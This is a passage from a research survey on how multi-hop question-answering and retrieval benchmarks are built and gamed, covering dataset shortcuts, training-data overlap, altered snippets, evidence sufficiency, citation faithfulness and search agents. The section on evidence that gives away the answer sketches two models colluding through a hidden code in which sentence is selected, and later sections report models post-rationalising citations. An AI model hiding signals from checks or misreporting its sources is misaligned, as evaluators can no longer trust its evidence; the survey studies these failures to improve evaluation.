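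The researchers took single-step questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions, and looked for pairs in which the answer to one question appears in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and the answer to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is Hifikepunye Pohamba. Together the two questions make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

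The most important step filters these pairs. The researchers deleted the linking name from the second question, leaving something like "Who succeeded ___?", and gave it to trained models with the right paragraph and nine others. If the models could still find the answer, the researchers dropped the pair as disconnected. They also dropped pairs whose first question the models could answer without any text. Only 26.5% of the candidates for the second position passed.

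They assembled the remaining pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four steps, and paid workers to phrase each one as a natural question. They kept the single-step questions, answers and paragraphs used in training out of the test set. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including distractors, which support other questions.

The table compares MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which uses fixed rules to combine facts. According to *ConRAG* (2026), one of 2WikiMultihopQA's 28 rules for inference questions is that a father's father is a paternal grandfather. All scores are F1, and the systems were trained on about 20,000 questions from each dataset.

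| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, people | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Answers, system that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Answers, disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Supporting paragraphs, disconnected reasoning | 93.0 | 98.5 | 63.4 |
| Supporting paragraphs, without the question | 67.6 | 92.0 | 0.0 |

The last row shows that, in 2WikiMultihopQA, a system could pick out nearly all the supporting paragraphs without seeing the question. This seems to be due to the choice of distractors. When Trivedi and colleagues took MuSiQue's distractors from all of Wikipedia, a system without the question scored 66.4 on supporting paragraphs instead of zero. Paragraphs that support questions evidently differ from random ones in ways that a model can learn.

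MuSiQue's lower scores for disconnected reasoning are harder to interpret, because the benchmark is also harder for systems that see all the paragraphs together. The same type of system scored 37.8 on MuSiQue by disconnected reasoning and 47.3 when it saw all the paragraphs together. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the figures were 63.4 and 79.5. In both cases, the score for disconnected reasoning was about 80% of the score with all the paragraphs. So shortcuts produce much lower scores on MuSiQue, but the systems of 2021 may have relied on them about as heavily on both benchmarks.

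A stricter edition pairs every question with a version that lacks the text for one of its steps, and gives credit only if the system judges both versions correctly. On this edition's test set, the system that reads one paragraph scored 2.3 F1, down from 35.7, while the best system scored 34.8, down from 52.3. This is better evidence that the best system did more than read paragraphs separately.

### Where models stand on MuSiQue

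Scores on MuSiQue have risen slowly. In *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu, 2023), a system that uses the links between Wikipedia pages reached 56.9 F1 on answers and 83.7 on supporting paragraphs. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026), two small general-purpose models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini, scored 53.5 and 57.8 with all 20 paragraphs in the prompt. Neither model had special training on the dataset, which would have taught it how the answers are usually phrased.

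*Toryx Stratum* (2026) reports an October 2026 comparison of eleven models. The five best were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The other six scored between 31.3% and 49.7% on exact match, a strict measure.

Faults in the annotations also limit scores. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) used a language model to judge whether the passages a search had found could answer each step of a question. The model judged them sufficient for only 81.7% of steps where they included the paragraph marked as evidence, and for 15.0% of steps where they did not, because another passage contained the fact. Some of these judgements may be wrong, but they suggest that the marked paragraphs are sometimes insufficient and sometimes unnecessary.

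There is indirect evidence that models now use more than one fact. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) varied the positions of the supporting passages among 18 documents, because models tend to overlook text in certain positions. On MuSiQue and one other benchmark, accuracy fell to the level expected for the passage in the worst position. A model that needed only one of the passages should have been affected less. Models that reason before answering did as well in long, noisy contexts as baselines that received only the supporting passages.

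*REALHOP* (2026) addresses the problem of prior knowledge by rebuilding 790 MuSiQue items with newly coined names as answers. The new items also contain sentences about competing entities, which make it harder to find an answer by its type alone. Annotators checked 100 of the items and found errors in two.

### When the evidence gives away the answer

Selected text can also reveal the answer without supporting it. Suppose one model selects a sentence, a second model answers from that sentence alone, and training rewards them only for right answers. For yes/no questions, the first model could work out the answer itself, then select the first sentence of the passage for "yes" and the last for "no". The second model would learn this code and answer correctly from irrelevant sentences. A test of faithfulness would not expose the problem, because the second model's answers would depend on the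 selected sentences.

Comparing the selections with human annotations would expose this crude code, but might miss a subtler one based on which of two relevant sentences is selected. Another check is to give the selected text to a model that was not trained with the selector and so never learned the code.

Written explanations have a similar weakness. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) cites earlier work on a method called RORA, which showed that an explanation can merely paraphrase the answer. If a second model then predicts the answer from the explanation, its success is weak evidence that the explanation contains a reason.

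Evidence labels can have artefacts too. Qiu and colleagues wanted to train a system to judge whether a set of passages supports an answer, refutes it or is insufficient. In a pilot, they used SciFact, a set of scientific claims with marked evidence, and made insufficient versions by removing or replacing that evidence. They trained simple programs on clues such as length and compared each with the intended system. The table gives each program's macro F1 (F1 averaged over the three labels) divided by the system's.

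| What the program uses | Score relative to the intended system |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.92 |
| The evidence alone | 1.29 |
| Length | 1.21 |
| Shared words | 1.41 |

A figure above 1 means the program did better than the system. The likely cause is how the researchers made the items. Removing a sentence shortens the text, and replacing it with a less relevant one usually means the text shares fewer words with the claim. Qiu and colleagues kept the pilot only as a warning.

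Their main dataset has 4,026 examples based on HotpotQA. Some insufficient versions lack one supporting fact, some contain text that shares many words with the question but lacks the necessary fact, and some contain only distractors. To make refuted answers, they changed names, numbers or dates, and they excluded answers that simply began with "not". The best shortcut again relied on shared words. Its macro F1 was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for the intended system and 0.18 for always choosing the most common label. The relative score of 0.68 is much better than in the pilot but still shows a moderate artefact.

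The system also used scores for how well each passage matched the question, and these scores came partly from how the researchers built the dataset. Without the scores, its macro F1 fell to 0.84.

In another check, the system always gave "supported" a higher probability with the full evidence than with part of it missing. But a program that counted shared words might also pass most of these comparisons, because removing a supporting fact usually removes shared words too.

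### Right evidence and a wrong answer

The opposite failure is to find all the evidence and still get the answer wrong. Diehl and Lim tested an agent, a language model that sees the titles of the paragraphs and chooses up to six paragraphs to read. It then answers in a separate step, using the question and the text it has read. The table shows the outcomes, in percent, for 1,000 questions per benchmark.

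| Benchmark | Model | Exact match | No match, evidence missing | No match, all evidence read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Haiku 4.5 | 54.3 | 17.1 | 28.6 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 58.8 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Haiku 4.5 | 60.2 | 3.0 | 36.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 65.6 | 7.9 | 26.5 |
| MuSiQue | Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.3 | 22.0 |
| MuSiQue | GPT-4.1 Mini | 44.6 | 37.5 | 17.9 |

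In 18% to 37% of cases, the agent had read every paragraph marked as evidence, but its answer did not match the reference. Some of these answers differed from the reference only in wording. On HotpotQA, for instance, Haiku's F1 was 72.6, far above its exact-match score.

Others are plainly errors of reasoning. One question asks for the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. The paragraphs identify Eleanor de Bohun as his mother and Mary de Bohun as Eleanor's sister, so the answer is Mary. Diehl and Lim ran two other methods on this question with GPT-4.1 Mini, and both read the necessary text. One method, which checks each step before taking it, went on to explore unrelated branches of the family and answered Lady Anne Neville. The other, which retries after a failure using written notes on what went wrong, named Humphrey's mother as his aunt in all five attempts.

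Supplying the missing paragraphs does not solve most of the other cases. When Diehl and Lim added them and repeated the final step, 26.8% of the answers became exact matches, compared with 1.4% when they repeated it without adding anything. The agent had already failed these questions, so they were probably harder than average.

Systems differ in how often their wrong answers come from faulty reasoning, and in which benchmark has the larger share of such errors. *PRISM* (2025), which describes a system that searches with several language models, reports that the system had already found all the evidence in about 53% of its wrong answers on MuSiQue and about 33% on 2WikiMultihopQA. In Diehl and Lim's study, the shares for Haiku were 37% on MuSiQue and 92% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

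*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) examined 100 wrong answers on MuSiQue from a seven-billion-parameter model that uses a simple word-matching search. The search had returned an irrelevant passage in 48 of them, and the model had the right facts but combined them wrongly in only 19. A system with a poor search seldom has the right facts to combine, so a low share of reasoning errors doesn't mean that it reasons well.

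## Retrieved snippets and what the model already knows

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents, puts the best-matching snippets into a language model's prompt and has the model write the answer. When such a system answers correctly, the model may have found the answer in the snippets or remembered it from training. Checking that the snippets contain the answer doesn't show which happened, because the model may not have needed them.

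### From no text to complete text

Researchers can learn more by asking a model the same question with different amounts of evidence. If the question is which country the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born in, a complete set of snippets includes the facts that Jørn Utzon designed the building and that he was born in Copenhagen, Denmark.

| Condition | What the model receives | What a right answer could rest on |
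|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question alone | Memory or luck |
| Irrelevant snippets | Passages about other buildings | Memory or luck |
| Partial snippets | Only the fact that Utzon designed it | The text, plus memory of where Utzon was born |
| Complete snippets | Both facts | The text, memory or both |

A model can score very differently with no snippets than with irrelevant ones. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a small version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 questions about well-known people and places, some of them asked more than once. The model got 83.7% right closed-book and 77.6% with ordinary retrieved snippets. With irrelevant snippets it got none right, because it followed its instructions to answer only from the snippets and declined every question, including those it could answer closed-book.

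If the model had been tested only with irrelevant snippets, it would have appeared to know nothing. The six-point gap between 83.7% and 77.6% may partly reflect different instructions, since the closed-book prompt told the model to use its own knowledge. Failed searches also caused some of the gap. For example, when asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered correctly without snippets but declined to answer with them.

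### Comparing answers question by question

Average scores don't show which answers the snippets changed. In the invented example below, a model answers 100 questions twice, once closed-book and once with complete snippets.

| | Right with snippets | Wrong with snippets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong closed-book | 34 | 26 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The 34 questions that went from wrong to right are the best evidence that the model used the snippets. A few may have changed by chance, since a model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice. If a second closed-book run turned 3 of the 60 wrong answers into right ones, we would credit the snippets with about 31 of the 34.

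The 36 questions that the model answered correctly both times don't show whether it read the snippets carefully or ignored them. The 4 answers that changed from right to wrong suggest that the snippets had some harmful influence, and the 26 that stayed wrong give no evidence that the model used the snippets successfully.

Subtracting the closed-book score from the score with snippets gives 30 points, which is the 34 gains minus the 4 losses. A model with 50 gains and 20 losses would have the same two scores, although the snippets affected far more of its answers. The whole table is therefore worth publishing.

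Closed-book scores vary widely between benchmarks and between models. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports that, without any text, its model correctly answered 67% of questions on KILT, a collection of tasks based on Wikipedia, but almost none on LOONG, which asks about figures in long documents. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 36.65% of 3,869 questions exactly right without retrieval, and Qwen3-32B answered 18.58%. The researchers wanted to compare search methods, so they sensibly chose Qwen3-32B to write the answers. It could answer fewer questions from memory, though still almost one in five.

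Another option is to remove the questions that models can answer closed-book. For *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long case files, the researchers had three models try all 1,604 questions without the files, then removed the 190 that more than one model got right. They had told the models to decline unless they were confident, so some questions that a model could have guessed probably remain.

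### Test questions that repeat the training data

A closed-book answer can come from general knowledge or from having seen the test question. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) measured how often a model could have seen the test question during training in three popular datasets. The makers had split the questions in each dataset at random into training and test sets. There were no exact duplicates, but people ask the same things in slightly different words, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

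| Dataset | Question also in the training set, reworded | Answer also in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

A program found the repeated answers. To find the repeated questions, three annotators compared 1,000 test questions from each dataset with similar training questions. In 81 of a sample of 100 matches, the two questions differed by only a word or two.

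The next table breaks down the exact-match scores on Natural Questions by type of overlap. The last row gives the scores of a program that copies the answer to the most similar training question.

| System | Retrieves text | All | Repeated question | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | Yes | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| DPR | Yes | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
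| T5-11B | No | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | No | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying program | No | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART did no better overall than the copying program, and it got almost nothing right when both the question and the answer were new. T5-11B beat both retrieval systems on repeated questions but fell far behind them on new questions. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are more likely to appear in a training set, so new answers tend to be more obscure. The retrieval systems also did worse on the new answers.

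The simple check worked for these older systems because they had learned the task from one known set of questions. It no longer works for current models, which train on a large part of the web. The nearest modern equivalent is *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), which searched the public training data of a model called Olmo 3 for problems equivalent to benchmark items. The search covered all of the later-stage training data and 1% of the earlier text. It found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. Seven standard filtering methods together removed only 0.57% of the MBPP matches and 10.87% of the CodeForces ones.

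Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and about as much on the other. If this is typical, dividing a test into repeated and new items, as Lewis and colleagues did, would miss much of the effect, because the new items benefit too. However, Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies of MuSR problems in the data they searched, so the experiment shows what such copies could do but doesn't show that copies raised Olmo 3's published score. Some of the gain may also come from worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, which were included in the training.

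None of these benchmarks consists of open factual questions, where there is some evidence of a smaller effect. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) tested models on spoken questions from three sets, including TriviaQA and Web Questions. The researchers removed test items that also occurred in the training data and compared the drop in performance with that from removing items at random. They found a significant drop for one training mix on one set, and concluded that the overlap had no major effect overall.

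Even without any overlap, a model may already know the facts. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models without search tools on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. The models answered 20% to 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. The paper therefore introduces 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model tested scored below 2% on these. The protection is temporary because later models will have trained on text from those 90 days. Agents that search the web can also come across published benchmark answers, which *Glasseek* (2026) calls external leakage, as opposed to internal leakage from training.

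### Snippets that contradict what the model knows

Altering the snippets can help show whether the model used them on the 36 invented questions it got right both times. If a researcher changes Utzon's birthplace to Stockholm and the model answers "Sweden", it must have used the snippet. An answer of "Denmark" is less clear, because the model may have read the snippet but still answered from what it had already learned.

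Fasolino replaced names or numbers in the retrieved passages or inserted negations. One edit placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. The model received three passages per question. In the table, the second column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passages, and the other two cover all runs.

| Passages altered | No longer right | Repeats an altered detail | Declines to answer |
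|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The altered passages kept the model from answering correctly much more often than they led it to repeat an altered detail. When all three passages were altered, the model mostly declined to answer. It also declined in more than half of the answers that repeated an altered detail, for instance by quoting the false detail and then saying that it lacked information. Counting every lost answer as a case of the model accepting the falsehood would therefore overstate how often it does so.

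The rows contain different questions, because a program can alter a passage only if it finds a suitable name, number or verb. Part of the rise from 35.7% to 72.0% could therefore be due to the difference in questions. Scoring can also introduce errors, since a program that only checks whether a response contains the reference answer "Paris" would mark "Madrid, not Paris" correct.

Text that mixes true and false details can be harder for a model than entirely fictitious text. In *MemoReason*, models' accuracy fell as the share of replaced names, dates and numbers rose towards 50%, then partly recovered when the researchers replaced all of them. A plausible explanation is that a half-altered document still triggers the model's memory of the real people and events, which then conflicts with the text.

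Following an altered snippet is good evidence that a model read it, but whether the model should follow it depends on the situation. If a recent snippet names a new prime minister, the model should trust it over its memory. If someone has tampered with the document, trusting it produces a false answer. A reading test may require the model to follow even a fictional passage.

*When Context Misleads* (2026) compares benchmarks where the right answer is the one in the text, such as SQuAD, with benchmarks where the text is false and the right answer is the real-world one, such as CounterFact. A model that always follows the text would do well on SQuAD and badly on CounterFact. To answer correctly despite false text, a model must also already know the answer. Without any text, the five models in the study scored 73.0% to 92.8% on CounterFact and roughly 25% to 32% on SQuAD, so they mostly had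 the knowledge to resist CounterFact's false text.

When a retrieved snippet conflicts with what the model already knows, the most useful response for a person who wants the truth is often to give both answers and point out the conflict. Many scoring rules don't account for this response.

### Whether the snippets are enough

To judge how a model should respond, researchers need to know whether the snippets were enough to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a text sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. This definition describes the text, whereas ERASER's sufficiency measure describes how a selection of text affects a model's confidence.

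Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The definition doesn't require the text to be true. If the question is who the current prime minister is, an old article that names a former one is sufficient but leads to a wrong answer.

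Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label whether each text was sufficient to answer its question. On 115 deliberately difficult cases, the model's labels agreed with human labels 93% of the time, compared with 81% for checking whether the reference answer appeared in the text. In *Lightweight Chunk Selection for Mobile Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain that such a check fails when a passage mentions the answer without the fact that connects it to the question, or supports the answer in different words. They therefore also label passages by sufficiency.

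Gemini labeled the text insufficient for 55.4% of a sample of MuSiQue questions, even though MuSiQue includes the paragraphs its makers marked as evidence. Some of those paragraphs are probably inadequate, but the labels may also be too strict. None of the 115 cases used to check Gemini came from MuSiQue, whose questions need up to four steps.

On three datasets, the larger models in the study correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions that had insufficient text. Joren and colleagues sorted these successes into eight types. Some were lucky guesses on yes/no questions or questions with few possible answers, and some were labelling errors. In others, the model filled a gap in the text. For example, one question was who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text described this as a video game and mentioned that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse,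 so the model only had to recognise that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. The remaining types were questions with too many steps, ambiguous questions and answers the model already knew.

The researchers believe prior knowledge explains most of the successes. They also report that models still answered many such questions correctly after the researchers excluded those the models got right closed-book. This doesn't rule out memory, because a closed-book test misses knowledge when a model declines to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, declined every question when it had no text, so if the exclusion relied on those responses, it removed no questions for that model.

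*Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* (Carragher, Jha and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation by looking for right answers that a system gave after its search had failed. By this measure, models trained on the WebQA benchmark relied more on memory than general-purpose models with retrieval did, and they were also more accurate (72% against 52%). But a failed search may still return useful partial evidence, as in the Mickey Mouse example, so not all of those right answers came from memory alone.

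When the text was insufficient, models also gave many wrong answers where they should have declined. Adding text made models decline less often, as the table shows.

| Model | Declined without text | Declined with text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Part of this change is desirable, since the text did answer some of the questions. But the models also attempted more answers when it didn't. All of them often gave wrong answers instead of declining, and the smallest, Gemma 27B, had particular difficulty. Even when the text was sufficient, wrong answers were usually more common than refusals, so better searches alone would not solve the problem.

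A system that declined whenever the text was insufficient would lose the 35% to 62% of answers that were correct anyway. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to answer. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. Whether to keep correct but unsupported answers depends on the benchmark's purpose. They help a person who just wants the answer, but they are failures in a test of whether a system detects incomplete evidence.

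Sufficiency is hard to judge one passage at a time. The two Utzon snippets, for example, are enough to answer the question about the architect's birthplace only when read together. On a later dataset of complete, incomplete and contradictory evidence by Qiu and colleagues, a system that judged each passage separately and averaged the results had a macro F1 of 0.65, while one that read all the passages together scored 0.89. Qiu and colleagues' own method did about as well as the second system, and better than GPT-4o, which scored 0.73. On HaluBench, where the task is to spot false answers, GPT-4o did much better than their method, so skill at judging sufficiency may not carry over to detecting falsehoods.

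### Supporting citations and citations the model used

Many systems cite a snippet after each statement, but the answer may not have come from that snippet. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it.

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that fact. The citation is correct, but it is unfaithful if the model produced the answer from its training and then looked for a document that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. Readers can't detect it from the output, which would be the same if the model had taken the answer from the document.

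They tested Command R+, a model designed to answer with citations, on Natural Questions:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", and add them to the end of another passage.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage.

The original supporting passage normally stays in the prompt, so a model has no need to cite the altered one. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random passage, in 57% when it was a relevant passage that the model had not cited before, and in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

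These rates have no baseline. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and subtracted how often it cited the same passage without the added words:

effect = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | no words added)

For passages that the model had already cited, the rate was 100% without the added words, because the researchers had chosen these passages for being cited. The raw rate of 79% to 90% with the added words therefore looks worse than it is. Wallat and colleagues' 55% has the same flaw if they counted any citation of the passage, rather than only citations for the copied statement.

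For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the baseline was zero, so the effect equaled the raw rate, which was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

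The missing baseline can't explain why Command R+ scored 57% on this kind of passage. The models and the citation rules differ. Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, so it could cite both the altered passage and the right one, whereas Qwen2.5-7B had to cite exactly one passage per sentence and could cite the altered passage only by dropping the right one.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers. None was less likely than the original model to follow the added words, and one, R-Search, was three points more likely to do so on the set of other web pages. This is unsurprising, because the rewards did not depend on the citations. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, and the agents received fixed passages, although they had learned to run their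 own searches.

Neither study establishes that the answers came from memory. A model could take its answer from the Heath Ledger article and then choose a citation by matching words. The tests do show that models choose citations unreliably, so a citation is not a reliable record of how the model found the answer. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite the altered one, since it does contain the words of the statement.

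Changing the fact in the cited passage is a more direct test of whether the model used that passage. If the citation is faithful, the model should change its answer, cite another source or answer from memory. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the citation was unfaithful, because another snippet may contain the same fact.

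## Evidence gathered by search agents

A search agent is a language model that decides what to look at. It sends a query, reads the results, opens a page or a stretch of video, and repeats this until it answers. An early guess can therefore affect everything the agent finds later.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, describe a question that gives several clues to a state and asks for its bird. The correct answer is Idaho's mountain bluebird. The agent GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, made the other clues fit, and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 checked one American state after another and got the right answer with almost the same number of searches.

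Answer options can steer a search in the same way. An agent that sees the four options for how Ostrey paid for its school can search for the miller's will and stop at the first page that mentions it. Without the options, the agent would have to discover the will on its own.

### Revealing the options late

Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested whether options help agents to search or only to choose an answer. Their method, Option-Delayed Replay, works as follows:

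1. An agent receives a question about a video without the options and searches until it answers. The researchers record every step.
2. They restore the agent to a chosen point in that search, with all its messages and everything its tools had returned.
3. They reveal the options and let the agent continue.

The researchers compared revealing the options at the start, halfway through and at the last step. Revealing them at the start is ordinary multiple choice. At the last step, the agent can no longer search and only has to pick an option.

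The researchers used six video benchmarks and first measured how accurately a model answers without the video. The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 3.6 Flash in percent. The "best rule" column instead gives the accuracy of the best of five rules that use no model, such as choosing the longest option or the one least like the others. The researchers picked the best rule for each benchmark after seeing the results, so these scores are somewhat higher than a rule chosen in advance would get.

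| Benchmark | Chance | Best rule | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 23.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 29.7 | 47.6 | 80.6 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 29.2 | 40.4 | 84.1 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 74.7 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 35.7 | 37.8 | 82.6 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 68.2 |

Without the video, the model kept an average of 29% of its advantage over chance. Some questions can be answered from the wording of the question and options. One in EgoSchema asks which two materials someone used to stir paint in a coconut shell, and only one option names two. Others need only general knowledge, such as the colour of Melania Trump's coat at the Helsinki summit.

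The researchers then ran the replay on three agents. Deep Video Discovery relies on captions of the video, Active Video Perception looks at the footage directly, and Gaia is a proprietary system whose workings the paper does not disclose. The table gives Gaia's accuracy in percent. For the last two columns, Gaia answered without seeing the options, and a second model either matched its open answer to the closest option or judged it against the text of the correct option.

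| Benchmark | Options from the start | Options halfway | Options at the last step | Open answer, matched | Open answer, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 85.5 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 78.4 | 55.5 |
| EgoSchema | 81.0 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 72.8 | 18.2 |
| LVBench | 82.3 | 81.1 | 79.2 | 67.8 | 58.7 |
| QBench-Video | 68.3 | 68.1 | 65.6 | 60.8 | 51.6 |
| Perception Test | 80.6 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 73.6 | 64.1 |
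| Video-MME v2 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 41.6 |

For all three agents on all six benchmarks, the last-step score was no more than 3.4 points below ordinary multiple choice. The options therefore seem to help mostly with choosing an answer. After seeing the options halfway, agents did search for clips more often (10.1% of their next actions, up from 4.0%), but their scores changed little.

Similar average scores can come from correct answers to different questions, so the options may still have steered individual searches. Showing the options only at the last step keeps them from influencing the search, but an agent can still guess correctly or use clues in their wording. Without any video, Gaia scored between 28% and 44% on these benchmarks.

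### Strict grading and wrong answer keys

Open answers scored low partly because of how they were graded. The judge rated each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted ratings of 80 or more as correct. By this rule, open answers scored 29.1 points lower than multiple choice on average. With a threshold of 50 the gap would be 13.0 points, and with 90 it would be 42.2. The judge may also give a low rating to an answer that describes the right event but is worded too differently from the correct option.

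This seems to matter most on EgoSchema, where the options are long summaries. The judge accepted only 18.2% of Gaia's answers, but 72.8% of the same answers were closest to the correct option. Matching answers to the closest option is too lenient, though, because a vague answer can be closer to the correct option than to the others.

Piercy and colleagues also report that last-step disclosure recovered 79% to 100% of the gap between Gaia's open and multiple-choice scores. With a threshold of 50 instead of the strict threshold, the range would be 33% to 100%. The 3.4-point comparison is better evidence because it doesn't involve the judge.

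Errors in the reference answers affect both formats. The researchers had 34 annotators recheck LVBench. The annotators judged 19 of its 1,549 questions unanswerable and changed the correct answer on 313 of the other 1,530, or 20.5%. In 94 of those cases, the correct answer moved to another of the original options. In the other 219, it moved to an option whose text the annotators had rewritten, so the 20.5% isn't the share of original keys that pointed to the wrong option. One original question listed "RACE TO RESCUE" as both A and D, but only D counted as correct.

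With the corrected answer keys, Gaia's score rose from 82.2% to 86.3% and Gemini's from 84.1% to 84.9%, which put Gaia ahead. The benchmark's other problem is that models can answer many of its questions without the video. The errors in the keys did not cause this, since the scores without video rose by only about one point after the correction.

### Right answers without the right footage

An agent can also answer correctly when nothing it looked at supports the answer. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *VideoSEAL* using LVBench, which marks the part of each video that contains the answer. They counted how often an agent answered correctly without looking at that part. They also had a language model judge whether the material the agent collected supported its answer. The table gives both as percentages of each agent's correct answers.

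| Agent | Missed the marked footage | Judged unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| LongVT | 88.9 | 70.8 |
| VideoAgent | 83.8 | 47.1 |
| DrVideo | 54.7 | 41.4 |
| Ego-R1 | 50.4 | 37.8 |
| VideoSEAL | 40.6 | 11.3 |

The middle column probably overstates the problem. An agent gets credit for finding the footage only if

overlap = time in both stretches / time in either stretch

is at least 0.05. If an agent watches five minutes of video that include the marked ten seconds, the overlap is 10/300 ≈ 0.03, and it counts as having missed them.

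Lucky guesses may account for much of the scores in the last column. VideoAgent scored about 42% on LVBench, which has four options per question. An agent that knew 23% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would get about the same score on average, and nearly half of its correct answers would be lucky guesses.

The researchers' own system, VideoSEAL, splits the work between two models. A planner looks for clips, and an inspector receives only the question and those clips, decides whether the clips are enough, and gives the answer. With the same training reward, accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 48.2% for a single agent that did both jobs.

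The inspector does not stop every unsupported answer. When the researchers gave it random clips from outside the marked footage, it still answered 24.2% of the time, and 61.1% of those answers were correct, compared with its ordinary LVBench score of 39.4%. Either other parts of the video also contained the answers, or the inspector answered the easiest questions from their wording or from general knowledge.

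### Searching a fixed collection

Agents that search the live web are hard to compare, because the web changes and nobody knows which pages support each answer. BrowseComp's 1,266 questions come with answers but no evidence. For Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, the remedy was a fixed collection of documents:

1. They gave OpenAI's o3 the questions and answers, and had it find web pages that support each clue.
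2. Fourteen students checked the pages and looked for missing evidence, which took more than 400 hours. They kept 830 questions.
3. The students marked which pages contain the final answer. The researchers call these gold pages, and there are 2.9 per question on average, among 6.1 evidence pages.
4. The researchers added distractors by searching Google for parts of each question, for a total of 100,195 documents.

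A gold page does not have to state the answer directly. For example, if a question asks how many papers someone has published, a page that lists seven of them counts as a gold page.
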